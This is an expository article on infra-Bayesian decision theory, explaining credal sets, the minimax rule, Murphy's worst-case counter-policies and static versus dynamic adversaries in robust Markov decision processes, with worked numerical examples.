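# Murphy as a worst-case adversary: expected loss as a maximum over counter-policies

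## Policies, losses and sets of permitted distributions

Infra-Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical theory of how an agent should act when it cannot describe the world exactly. An agent is anything that chooses actions and receives observations, such as a person or a computer program. In ordinary Bayesian theory, each of the agent's hypotheses describes its surroundings completely, down to the probability of every observation. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, or law, only limits what the surroundings may do. The agent imagines an adversary, nicknamed Murphy, who knows how the agent will act and picks the most harmful possibility the law allows. The agent then compares its plans by their expected loss against Murphy.

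Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out the theory in 2020, as part of a search for AI systems that could be proved to behave well. Much of the material is older. The description of agents comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards or losses. Kosoy said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that the treatment of uncertainty comes from imprecise probability, a field already used in decision theory and mathematical economics.

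### Turns, policies and discounted loss

At each turn $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ the agent performs an action and then receives an observation, both from finite sets. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far. A policy gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each possible action, for every history. An environment gives a probability for each possible observation, for every history and every action that may follow it. The probability of a history under a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\mu$ is the product of the probabilities that $\pi$ gives to its actions and $\mu$ gives to its observations.

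Each turn also costs the agent a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, which depends on what has happened up to and including that turn. The total loss is a weighted sum,

$$L_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\ell_t ,$$

where the discount rate $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the weights add up to 1, so the total loss also lies between 0 and 1, however long the agent lives. An agent with a small $\gamma$ cares mostly about the present. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the first ten turns carry about 65% of the weight, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ they carry less than 10%, so an agent with the higher rate can afford a long spell of trial and error.

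Brittany Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) uses the example of a hungry bird that can step on one of three levers each turn, which release seeds with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. The loss is 0 on a turn with seeds and 1 on a turn without them. One possible policy is to ignore the third lever, toss a coin to choose between the other two on the first turn, and afterwards stay with a lever that has just released seeds and switch when it has not.

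On the first turn its expected loss is $0.5 \cdot 0.1 + 0.5 \cdot 0.5 = 0.3$. The second turn depends on how the first one went:

| First turn | Probability | Next lever | Chance of no seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever 1, seeds | 0.45 | Lever 1 | 0.1 |
| Lever 1, no seeds | 0.05 | Lever 2 | 0.5 |
| Lever 2, seeds | 0.25 | Lever 2 | 0.5 |
| Lever 2, no seeds | 0.25 | Lever 1 | 0.1 |

Multiplying across the rows and adding gives 0.22. The same method gives an expected loss of $\tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{2}{15}(0.4)^t$ at turn $t$, and the discounted sum at $\gamma = 0.9$ is 0.1875. A bird that knew the levers would step on the first one every time and have an expected loss of 0.1.

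### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

That calculation requires the probabilities of the levers, which the bird does not know. A Bayesian agent handles this by listing candidate environments and giving each a prior probability. It updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as it makes observations, and follows the policy with the smallest expected loss averaged over the list.

The good theorems about such agents require the true environment to be on the list with probability above zero. This condition is called realizability, and a prior that meets it is said to contain a "grain of truth". When it holds, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins shows that the agent's predictions for the policy it actually follows come to match the true probabilities.

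When it fails, the predictions may never settle on anything useful. Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) gives the example of an agent that watches a sequence of coin flips, assumes they are independent with some unknown bias, and considers every bias equally likely at the start. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, its probability for heads on the next flip is $(h+1)/(n+2)$ (Laplace's rule of succession). If the flips in fact alternate strictly between heads and tails, this probability tends to 1/2, so the agent misses the pattern but still gets the frequency right. Suppose instead that the flips come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on). After seven flips the agent has seen five heads and gives another head probability 6/9, just before eight tails in a row. After fifteen flips it gives tails probability 11/17,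 and sixteen heads follow. The agent never stops making this mistake, and it takes longer to correct each time.

Adding doubling runs to the list of hypotheses would still leave some other sequence that causes the same trouble. Kosoy and Appel worry that no list of hypotheses will be adequate for an agent in the real world. The agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so none of them can be more complex than the agent. But the world contains the agent, and may contain others that are cleverer. Kosoy described a version of this problem on AXRP as the paradox that nobody can give an agent a reliable prediction of its own behaviour, because the agent might read it and do the opposite. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, likewise call realizability implausible for any agent in an open-ended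 world.

The argument from complexity is not conclusive, because an agent can sometimes identify a function that it could never compute, as a commenter on Gelb's post pointed out. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every two points are linked, or the size of the largest group in which no two are. Both are hard to compute in general, but a single query can distinguish them. If the agent submits a network of $n$ points with every link present, the answer is $n$ in the first case and 1 in the second. Another commenter agreed but called such cases contrived, and thought it extremely implausible that a class of hypotheses could be possible to write down, feasible to learn and also contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right, though nobody has proved it.

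In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor (Appel's pen name) proposes that the agent try to learn and exploit any simple properties of its environment, since the environment as a whole may be too complex for the agent to learn. Kosoy's example is a world made of an endless string of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0. The odd-numbered bits might follow no computable rule. A hypothesis that specifies the even bits and leaves the odd ones entirely open can still be true, and it is useful to an agent that has to guess bits.

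### Uncertainty without probabilities

A hypothesis with gaps is compatible with many probability distributions, so the theory represents it by a set of them. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who wrote about unmeasurable uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921).

Daniel Ellsberg illustrated it in 1961 with an urn that holds 100 balls, some red and some black, in a proportion unknown to the observer. Suppose she learns that at most 25 of them are red, and nothing else. The chance $p$ of drawing a red ball then lies between 0 and 0.25, and she has no grounds for thinking any value in that range likelier than any other. (Nor has she grounds for thinking them all equally likely, which would be a definite claim about how somebody filled the urn.)

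The interval $[0, 0.25]$ is a credal set, meaning a closed convex set of probability distributions. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two distributions in it. An urn with 100 balls allows only 26 values of $p$, from 0 to 0.25 in steps of 0.01. But an observer who admits both 0 and 0.01, and won't weigh one against the other, can hardly rule out that someone chose between the two urns by tossing a coin. Such mixtures fill the gaps between the 26 values. A set is closed if it includes its boundary. Without the endpoint 0.25, $p$ could get ever closer to 0.25 without reaching it, and there would be no worst case.

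Suppose instead that the observer learns only that one colour accounts for at least 75 of the balls, but not which colour. The possible values of $p$ then form two separate intervals, $[0, 0.25]$ and $[0.75, 1]$. Their union is closed but not convex, since an even mixture of 0.25 and 0.75 is 0.5, which falls in the gap. Filling the gap gives the whole interval $[0, 1]$, which no longer reflects what she learned but leaves the worst-case expected loss on a single draw unchanged. The expected loss of any given action is linear in $p$, so it is largest at one end of the interval, and both ends were already in the set. The theory can therefore require convex sets without affecting the worst-case calculation.

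Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Kosoy why the agent should not simply average over its credal set. She answered that the average is again a single distribution, which gives definite predictions about everything. In the string of bits, it would assign definite probabilities to the odd-numbered bits, which the agent knows it cannot model. In the urn example, averaging $p$ evenly over the interval gives 0.125, and the observer then behaves just like someone who knows that one ball in eight is red.

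### The minimax rule and Murphy

Without an average, the agent needs some other way to rank its actions. The minimax rule is to take the action whose expected loss is smallest when the least favourable distribution in the set holds:

$$\text{choose } a \text{ to minimise } \max_{P \in C}\; \mathbb{E}_{o \sim P}\big[\ell(a,o)\big],$$

where $C$ is the credal set and $\ell(a,o)$ is the loss from action $a$ when the outcome is $o$. Grünwald and Halpern (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, describe it as perhaps the best-studied and most common approach to decisions with sets of distributions. They credit it to Wald (1950) and to Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), among others; Gilboa and Schmeidler derived it from axioms about preferences.

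Suppose the observer of the first urn, which has at most 25 red balls, must guess the colour of the next ball and loses 1 if she is wrong. Guessing red has a worst-case expected loss of 1, because there may be no red balls. Guessing black has a worst-case expected loss of 0.25, so under the minimax rule she guesses black. If she can also skip the guess by accepting a certain loss of 0.2, then under the minimax rule she skips, since 0.2 is less than 0.25. Her colleague, who averaged the set into a single probability of 0.125 for red, would still guess black, because his expected loss of 0.125 is less than 0.2.

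This timidity is sometimes an advantage. Gelb describes a powerful predictor called Omega, who has two yes-or-no questions and chooses one to ask. Each question has an even chance that the answer is yes. The other player may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins \$1.10 and a wrong one loses \$1. Bob, a Bayesian, has a single joint distribution over the true answers and Omega's choice of question. Whatever that distribution is, once he hears the question he gives at least one of the two replies a probability of 1/2 or more, and he expects to gain at least five cents by betting on it. So he always bets. But Omega knows both the true answers and how Bob would reply to each question, and asks one that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. If the two answers are independent, Bob gets the question wrong three times in four and loses 47.5 cents a round on average.

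Ingrid, who is infra-Bayesian, leaves open how Omega chooses. Her credal set contains every way in which the choice of question might depend on the true answers. Any fixed plan of betting does badly under some member of that set, while declining yields zero under all of them, and so she declines. (If she could toss a coin that Omega could not foresee, she would be right half the time whatever the question and could bet at a profit. The example depends on Omega's being able to predict the replies.)

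Omega wants to harm Bob, but most applications have no such adversary, and Murphy is a way of talking about the maximum in the formula. The name comes from Kosoy and Appel's sequence of posts, where Diffractor uses it for "whatever force is picking the worst-case environment", presumably after the adage that anything that can go wrong will. Grünwald and Halpern, who describe the same role as a bookie playing against the agent, say that people who use the rule seldom face an opponent who wants them to suffer. They prepare for the worst distribution in the set because they don't know which one holds. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected loss is no higher than the worst case and may be a good deal lower.

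An agent who acts over many turns needs a credal set for each situation it might find itself in, and several fields have closely related objects for this purpose. Operations research and reinforcement learning use the "robust Markov decision process", in which the agent moves between states whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in some set. Aryal and colleagues trace the idea to 2005 work by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui. The infra-Bayesian literature uses the terms "infra-POMDP law" and "supra-POMDP". A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent may not see the state directly. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses "supra-POMDP" and calls Murphy's counter-policy, the rule by which Murphy chooses, a "copolicy".

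Texts also differ in their sign conventions. Some, including Aryal and colleagues', use rewards instead of losses. Murphy then minimizes the reward and the agent maximizes that minimum, so the rule becomes "maximin". If the reward is 1 minus the loss, a worst-case reward of 0.7 corresponds to a worst-case loss of 0.3.

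## How the worst-case expected loss is defined

The observer of the urn makes one decision, and Murphy responds with one choice. When an agent acts over many turns, Murphy chooses on every turn, and a law specifies what he may choose in each situation.

### The parts of a law

A law consists of

- a finite set $S$ of states, which are the different conditions the world can be in;
- a starting state $s_0$;
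- an observation map $B$, which gives, for each state, the observation that the agent receives when the world enters it;
- a transition set $K(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and action $a$, which contains the permitted distributions over the next state.

Each transition set is a credal set. If each set contains only one distribution, the law is an ordinary POMDP and Murphy has no choices to make.

Gelb's *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* has an example about a group that looks after a population of Sumatran tigers. There are two states, extant and extinct, and the population starts extant. Each year the group either manages the population, with measures against poaching, or does nothing and uses its resources elsewhere. Under management the tigers die out within the year with probability 0.06. Without management the probability depends on how well the subpopulations are connected, which is hard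 to measure. The group's best estimates are 0.2 if connectivity is 25% and 0.08 if it is 50%, and it thinks the true probability lies between these. So $K(\text{extant}, \text{manage})$ contains one distribution, and $K(\text{extant}, \text{do nothing})$ contains every distribution that gives extinction a probability from 0.08 to 0.2. Once the tigers are extinct they stay extinct under either action.

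The group in this example always knows the state, so the example doesn't need an observation map. If the group instead learned only whether anyone saw a tiger each year, the law would need three states: extinct, extant with a sighting, and extant without one. The observation map would give "seen" for the second state and "not seen" for the other two. The same method works for any unreliable instrument, because a state can include both the reading and the condition that produced it.

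### One turn, in order

Each turn has four steps:

1. The agent takes an action $a$, which its policy chooses on the basis of the history $h$ of earlier actions and observations.
2. Murphy picks a distribution from $K(s,a)$, where $s$ is the current state.
3. The next state $s'$ is a random draw from that distribution.
4. The agent receives the observation $B(s')$ and suffers the loss for the turn.

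The agent never sees the distribution that Murphy picked, and it learns about $s'$ only from the observation. After a year without sightings, the group can't tell whether the tigers are gone. Even if it knew they were, it couldn't tell whether the probability had been 0.08 or 0.2.

Murphy chooses after the action and before the draw. The next section changes that order and looks at what happens to the result.

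(Texts also differ on when the loss falls. Gelb's version charges it for the state and action at the start of the turn, so the outcome of an action counts one turn late. A commenter found this confusing, and another replied that a shift of one turn hardly affects the results the theory is after.)

### Counter-policies and the formula

Murphy's behaviour over the agent's whole life is a counter-policy $\psi$. For every history $h$, state $s$ and action $a$ it gives a distribution

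$$\psi(h,s,a) \in K(s,a).$$

The transition set depends only on the current state and action, but Murphy's choice within it may depend on everything that has happened. He can pick 0.08 for the tigers in some years and 0.2 in others, or base the choice on how often the group has managed the population before.

A policy $\pi$ and a counter-policy $\psi$ together leave nothing open except ordinary chance. The probability that the agent takes action $a$ and the world then moves to state $s'$ is

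$$\pi(a \mid h)\cdot \psi(h,s,a)(s'),$$

and the probability of a longer course of events is the product of such factors, one for each turn. From these probabilities follows an expected total loss, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\psi}[L_\gamma]$. The worst-case expected loss of $\pi$ under the law $\Theta$ is the largest value that Murphy can give it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\Theta(\pi)}[L_\gamma] \;=\; \max_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\psi}[L_\gamma],$$

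where the maximum runs over all counter-policies that the law permits. It is a maximum over complete plans. Murphy doesn't have to do as much damage as possible on each turn, and he may accept a small loss for the agent now in return for a larger one later.

Gelb's definition also lets Murphy remember every earlier state, which $\psi(h,s,a)$ does not. The extra memory doesn't help him, because the agent reacts only to actions and observations, and the future transition sets depend only on the current state. Two pasts that agree on $h$ and $s$ therefore leave him in the same position.

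### Two levers and two turns

The hungry bird provides a small example. It now has two levers, $a$ and $b$, and two turns. Lever $b$ fails to release seeds with probability exactly 0.4. Lever $a$ fails with a probability that Murphy picks from $[0.2, 0.5]$, afresh each time the bird steps on it. A turn without seeds costs the bird 1, and the total here is simply the sum over the two turns, without discounting. As a law, this has one state for "seeds" and one for "no seeds", and the transition sets are the same in both. (A law whose permitted distributions depend only on the action is an infra-bandit.)

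Suppose the bird's policy is to step on $a$, then to stay with $a$ if seeds came out and to switch to $b$ if none did. Let $p_1$ be the probability of failure that Murphy picks on the first turn, and $p_2$ the one he picks on the second turn if the bird is still on $a$. The first turn costs $p_1$ on average. With probability $p_1$ the bird then moves to $b$ and can expect to lose 0.4, and with probability $1-p_1$ it stays with $a$ and can expect to lose $p_2$. The total is

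$$p_1 + 0.4\,p_1 + (1-p_1)\,p_2 .$$

Murphy has four extreme counter-policies, in which each probability is at one end of its range:

| $p_1$ | $p_2$ | First turn | Second turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.08 + 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.08 + 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.20 + 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 + 0.25 | 0.95 |

The worst-case expected loss of this policy is 0.95. A bird that steps on $b$ both times has an expected loss of 0.80 whatever Murphy's policy is, because he has no choice to make when the bird steps on $b$. Stepping on $b$ both times is therefore the better policy under the minimax rule, even though the first policy does better in two of the four rows and equally well in a third.

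Murphy's best plan here is to make lever $a$ as bad as he can every time. In a longer version of the game, discussed later, he has a reason to hold back at first.

### Why there is always a worst case

The worst-case expected loss is defined as a maximum, but some games don't have one. Suppose Murphy can end a game on any turn, and the agent loses $1 - 1/n$ if Murphy ends it on turn $n$ and nothing if he never ends it. Murphy has no best counter-policy, because ending the game one turn later always increases the loss, but never ending it reduces the loss to zero. Two facts together guarantee that a maximum exists for laws with discounted losses.

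With finitely many turns, actions, observations and states, some counter-policy attains the maximum expected loss. There are finitely many combinations of $h$, $s$ and $a$, and a counter-policy is a list with one distribution for each. Each distribution comes from a closed and bounded set, so the set of all such lists is also closed and bounded, and it is compact because the lists are finite. The expected loss is a sum of products of numbers on the list, multiplied by constants that come from the policy and the losses, so it varies continuously with the list. A continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. In the lever example, the compact set is the square of all pairs $(p_1, p_2)$ between 0.2 and 0.5, and the function is $1.4\,p_1 + p_2 - p_1 p_2$.

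If the agent lives forever, the list is infinite, but the set of lists is still compact by Tychonoff's theorem on products of compact sets. Continuity now follows from the discounting. The turns after the first $T$ have a combined weight of $\gamma^T$, so leaving them out changes the expected loss by at most $\gamma^T$, whatever Murphy does in them. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $T = 50$, that is about 0.005. The expected loss over the first $T$ turns is continuous by the argument for finitely many turns, and it converges uniformly over all counter-policies to the true expected loss as $T$ grows, so the true expected loss is also continuous.

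The proof in *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* uses infinite histories instead of states. It treats two histories as close if they first differ at a late turn, and shows that the space of all infinite histories is then compact. The expectation of a continuous loss varies continuously with the distribution over histories, and a credal set of such distributions is compact, so some distribution in the set attains the maximum expected loss. This proof also covers laws with infinitely many states.

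### Why mixtures make no difference

The transition sets are convex by definition, but what someone knows about the world may not be. The bird might know that lever $a$ has only two settings, with failure probabilities 0.2 and 0.5, but not which one applies on any given turn. The law would replace these two values with the whole interval between them. On a single draw from the urn, this was harmless because the expected loss was linear in $p$. Over several turns, the expected loss is no longer linear in all of Murphy's choices together, as the product $p_1 p_2$ shows, but it is still linear in each one separately.

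To see this in general, hold all of Murphy's choices fixed except the distribution $q$ that he picks at one particular $h$, $s$ and $a$. This combination can come up at most once, since the history gets longer every turn. The expected loss then has the form

$$\alpha + \beta \sum_{s'} q(s')\, v(s'),$$

where $\beta$ is the probability that the combination comes up at all, $v(s')$ is the expected loss from then on if the next state is $s'$, and $\alpha$ covers everything else. If $q$ is a mixture of two distributions, the result is the same mixture of two expected losses, and it can't exceed the larger of them. So Murphy can swap the mixture for one of its two ingredients without reducing the agent's loss. He can go through his list in this way and replace every mixture by a distribution that was in the set before anyone filled it in. With infinitely many turns he does this for the first $T$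 turns, and the rest can change the outcome by no more than $\gamma^T$, which is as small as he likes.

The maximum is therefore the same for a transition set and for its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. As Gelb notes, when a transition set is the convex hull of finitely many distributions, Murphy can restrict himself to those distributions. This is why four rows were enough for the table.

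Murphy also gains nothing by randomising. If he tosses a coin to decide between two counter-policies, the agent's expected loss is the average of its expected losses under the two. A coin toss between the first and last rows of the table gives 0.695, while a single counter-policy could give 0.95. If he tosses a new coin every turn, he is in effect picking a mixture from the transition set, which he could have picked directly. Whether the agent gains by randomising depends on what Murphy can see, which the next section covers.

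### The same number without Murphy

The bird's law can be restated as a condition on environments: the probability of no seeds must be 0.4 whenever the bird steps on $b$, and from 0.2 to 0.5 whenever it steps on $a$. Many environments meet this condition. In one, lever $a$ has a constant failure probability of 0.3. In another, it wears out, and its failure probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5. In a third, it fails with probability 0.5 after a success and 0.2 after a failure. The environments that meet the condition are exactly Murphy's permitted counter-policies, so the worst-case expected loss is the largest expected loss that the policy has in any of them.

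Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define consistency this way from the start. They use rewards rather than losses, so their worst case is a minimum. An environment is consistent with one of their models if, after every history, the distribution it gives for each action lies in the set the model assigns to that action. They stress that nature need not settle on one distribution per action. Its choice may change over time and depend on what the agent has done. One of their examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities work fairly well for the objects it handles, but the people around it may react to their earlier dealings with it in ways that are hard to predict.

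Hidden states add a step, because Murphy's choice can then depend on a state that doesn't appear in the history. Once his counter-policy $\psi$ is fixed, however, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hidden state after any history. Averaging over the hidden states gives a probability for the next observation:

$$\mu_\psi(o \mid h,a) \;=\; \sum_{s} P_\psi(s \mid h) \sum_{s' :\, B(s') = o} \psi(h,s,a)(s').$$

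The agent's policy doesn't appear in this expression because the agent's actions depend only on the history, so they give no further information about the state. Hence $\mu_\psi$ is an ordinary environment, and any policy has the same expected loss in $\mu_\psi$ as against $\psi$.

This leads to a second way of writing a law, without states. A "crisp causal law" assigns to each policy $\pi$ a credal set $\Theta(\pi)$ of distributions over infinite histories. This set is the closed convex hull of the distributions that $\pi$ produces in a given set of environments. ("Crisp" means that the uncertainty is represented by a credal set; the full theory has more general objects.) Taking the hull does not change the maximum, for the same reason as before.

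Gelb proves that the two descriptions are equivalent. The construction just given turns every supra-POMDP, the description with states and transition sets, into a set of environments $\mu_\psi$, which generate a causal law. For the other direction, Gelb starts from a causal law and collects every environment compatible with it, meaning that for each policy the resulting distribution over histories lies in the set that the law assigns to that policy. Each state of the new supra-POMDP is a pair of one of these environments and the history so far. Murphy picks the environment at the start. That environment then fixes all the probabilities, so every later transition set contains only one distribution.

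Going from a causal law to a supra-POMDP and back returns the original law, because the compatible environments include those that generated the law and none of them produces a distribution outside the law's sets. Going from a supra-POMDP to a causal law and back may return a different supra-POMDP. For example, adding a state that the world never reaches changes the supra-POMDP but not the causal law.

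The construction needs slightly more than the four parts listed above, because Murphy has to pick the starting state from a credal set. Adding one idle turn at the beginning gives the same effect in a law with a single starting state. The construction also needs infinitely many states, so it is impractical for calculation, but it shows that Murphy can make all his decisions in advance. A counter-policy includes a reply to everything that might happen, so it makes no difference whether he picks distributions turn by turn or picks a whole environment before the first turn.

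### Evaluating a policy and choosing one

The formula for the worst-case expected loss contains one maximum and no minimum. It evaluates a policy that somebody has already specified, and the policy may be a foolish one. The agent's own problem is to find a policy with the smallest value:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\psi}[L_\gamma].$$

Murphy gets to choose a new counter-policy for every policy that the agent considers. With two levers and two turns there are eight policies without randomisation, which is few enough to go through them all:

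| First turn | After seeds | After no seeds | Worst-case expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $a$ | $a$ | 1.00 |
| $a$ | $a$ | $b$ | 0.95 |
| $a$ | $b$ | $a$ | 0.95 |
| $a$ | $b$ | $b$ | 0.90 |
| $b$ | $a$ | $a$ | 0.90 |
| $b$ | $a$ | $b$ | 0.86 |
| $b$ | $b$ | $a$ | 0.84 |
| $b$ | $b$ | $b$ | 0.80 |

Each row comes from a separate maximisation, and the minimum over the rows is 0.80, so stepping on $b$ both times is the minimax policy. The policy from the example, in the second row, has a worst-case expected loss 0.15 higher. This difference is its regret against the law, which becomes important once the agent has to learn which law holds.

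A minimax policy always exists. Two policies that agree on the first $T$ turns have worst-case expected losses within $\gamma^T$ of each other, because they are indistinguishable in every environment until then. The worst-case expected loss is therefore a continuous function of the policy. The set of deterministic policies is compact, and *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* concludes that one or more of them attain the minimum.

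Finding one by writing out a table soon becomes impractical. The bird has 128 policies for three turns and more than two billion for five, and each needs its own maximum over counter-policies. A later section shows how to avoid the table by working backwards from the last turn.

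## What Murphy knows and when he chooses

In the previous section, Murphy saw the agent's action before he picked a distribution, and he could pick a new one every turn. A worst-case analysis can instead make him choose before the agent acts, or choose once and keep that choice, and this can greatly change the worst-case expected loss.

### Before or after the action

Suppose the agent guesses a bit and loses 1 if the guess is wrong, and the law permits every distribution over the two values. If Murphy sees the guess first, he makes the other value certain, so every policy loses 1. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because Murphy sees the resulting guess.

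Now suppose Murphy has to pick one distribution that applies whatever the guess is. He still knows the policy, so he knows that the agent guesses 1 with probability $x$, but he doesn't know how the toss will fall. If he makes the bit 1 with probability $q$, the expected loss is

$$x(1-q) + (1-x)\,q .$$

This is linear in $q$, so its maximum is the larger of $x$ and $1-x$, reached at $q=0$ or $q=1$. A deterministic guess still loses 1, since anyone who knows a deterministic policy also knows the action. A fair coin reduces the loss to 1/2, and no policy does better.

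Murphy's knowledge of the policy therefore does not increase the loss of an agent with a private coin. Even if the agent knew $q$ before it guessed, Murphy could set $q = 1/2$ and inflict the same loss. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, study games of this kind, in which Nature does not respond to the agent's action and the two sides in effect move at the same time. They show that under broad conditions the smallest worst-case loss equals the largest loss that Nature could guarantee by moving first.

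For a single turn, the two orders of play correspond to the two sides of the inequality

$$\max_{P}\sum_a \pi(a)\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(a,o)] \;\le\; \sum_a \pi(a)\,\max_{P}\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(a,o)].$$

On the right, Murphy sees the action and picks a separate distribution for each one. The result is an average of the worst-case losses of the single actions, so randomising can't bring it below the smallest of them. On the left, Murphy must pick one distribution for all the actions. Randomising may then help, but it doesn't always. With the urn that holds at most 25 red balls out of 100, black is the better guess under every permitted distribution, so an observer who guesses red with probability $x$ raises her worst-case loss from 0.25 to $0.25 + 0.5x$, or to $x$ if $x$ is more than 1/2.

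Randomising also doesn't help if every distribution has exactly one best action, as Grünwald and Dawid point out. Suppose the agent announces a number $r$ from 0 to 1 instead of a bit, and loses the square of the difference between $r$ and the bit. It loses 1/4 if it announces 1/2, whatever the bit is, but loses 1/2 on average if it tosses a coin between 0 and 1. The coin helps in the original game because both guesses are equally good at $q = 1/2$, so the agent can mix them without raising its expected loss there.

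Either order can be the right model. A card already lying face down stays the same whatever the agent guesses, but a competitor who watches the agent can react. The literature on robust Markov decision processes has names for both cases. A set of transition probabilities is "sa-rectangular" if nature chooses separately for each state and action, and "s-rectangular" if it chooses separately for each state only. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains that under s-rectangularity nature can't observe the agent's last action, so it must allow for every action the agent might have taken.

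The laws of the previous section have a transition set $K(s,a)$ for each state and action, so Murphy sees the action before he chooses. They can still represent the card if Murphy picks its value on an earlier turn and has no choice left when the agent guesses. He picks between a state in which the card is 0 and one in which it is 1, and the observation map gives the same observation for both states.

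Gelb nevertheless uses only deterministic policies. A stochastic policy requires a source of randomness that the environment can't affect, and a computer's random number generator may be biased, insecure or open to outside influence. Gelb therefore treats using a generator as an action. The agent chooses which distribution to sample from, and its next observation contains the generator's output along with whatever else happens. The law then has to specify how far the agent can trust the generator.

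In the guessing game, the agent would have a third action, "guess what the coin shows". If the transition set for this action contains only distributions under which the coin is fair and independent of the bit, the agent's expected loss is 1/2. If the set requires a fair coin but allows any correlation with the bit, Murphy makes the two differ every time and the agent loses 1. The coin lands heads half the time in both cases, so an agent that checked its generator only for bias couldn't tell which case it was in.

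### Each turn or once for all

Next, suppose the agent performs action $a$ twice. Each time, it receives a bad observation with probability between 0.2 and 0.5, and it loses 1 if the two observations differ.

If Murphy has to use one probability $p$ for both turns, the expected loss is $2p(1-p)$. This increases with $p$ up to 1/2, so he picks 0.5 and the agent loses 0.50. If he chooses afresh, he can wait for the first observation. After a good one he picks 0.5, and the second observation differs with probability 0.5. After a bad one he picks 0.2, and it differs with probability 0.8. With probability $p_1$ of a bad observation on the first turn, the total is

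$$0.5\,(1-p_1) + 0.8\,p_1 = 0.5 + 0.3\,p_1 ,$$

which is 0.65 at $p_1 = 0.5$.

The extra 0.15 comes entirely from Murphy's ability to react. If he could use different probabilities on the two turns but had to choose both in advance, the expected loss would be $p_1 + p_2 - 2p_1p_2$, and its maximum would again be 0.50.

A law is rectangular if Murphy's choice at one state, action and turn does not restrict his choices at any other. When he chooses afresh, the law in this example is rectangular. When one probability has to serve for both turns it is not, because a choice of 0.5 on the first turn rules out 0.2 on the second. (The name comes from geometry. The permitted pairs $(p_1, p_2)$ fill a square in the first case, and only its diagonal in the second.)

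Any law written with transition sets is rectangular over its own states, because a counter-policy may pick any member of $K(s,a)$ regardless of its picks elsewhere. Such a law can still express a choice made once and for all if the agent cannot see the full state. Let each state be a pair of a fixed probability $p$ and the latest observation, and let the agent see only the observation. Murphy picks $p$ on an idle turn at the start, and every transition set after that contains only the distribution that $p$ determines. A law with finitely many states can include only finitely many values of $p$, such as 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, but a finer list can approximate the whole interval as closely as desired. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* uses the same device on a larger scale to prove that Murphy can pick a whole environment at the start. Hidden states do make a minimax policy harder to compute,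 as a later section explains.

#### The guessing game, repeated

A once-for-all choice helps the agent most when it has time to learn what the choice was. Suppose the agent guesses a bit every turn and sees the right answer afterwards, with a discount rate of $\gamma = 0.9$. The smallest worst-case expected loss it can achieve is then:

| Murphy sets the bit | After seeing the guess | Before the guess |
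|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 1 | 0.5 |
| Once, on the first turn | 0.1 | 0.05 |

In the bottom row, after the first turn the agent repeats the answer it has seen, so it loses only on the first turn, which carries a tenth of the weight. The same policy would lose 0.95 against a Murphy who sets the bit every turn, because he would switch the bit after the first turn and leave it there.

In his lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) uses a similar game to show that the best policy against an adversary who chooses once and for all may have to depend on the history. The agent guesses every second turn and collects rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, his formulas give a worst-case return of about 2.37 for an agent that tosses a coin each time, and about 4.29 for one that tosses a coin once and then uses what it has learnt. An agent that knew the answer from the start would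 get 4.74.

In both games Murphy fixes one of two values. If he could fix any probability, he would choose 1/2, and the agent would have nothing to learn and would keep losing half the time. Mixtures made no difference in the previous section because no combination of history, state and action came up twice, so the loss was linear in each choice. When Murphy makes one choice that applies to every turn, the loss is no longer linear in it, and allowing him any probability between 0 and 1 raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.5. With hidden states, Murphy can toss a coin at the start to decide which value to fix, but the agent still learns the result after one turn, so its expected loss remains 0.05.

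#### When the difference disappears

In work on robust Markov decision processes, a static adversary chooses once and for all, while a dynamic one chooses every turn. Iyengar proved in 2005 that the two are equally harmful to a stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state), provided that the states are visible and the adversary's choices at different states and actions are independent. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes his explanation that a dynamic adversary has no reason to change his reply if the agent always does the same thing in a given state. But an agent that faces a static adversary can gain by changing its behaviour as it learns.

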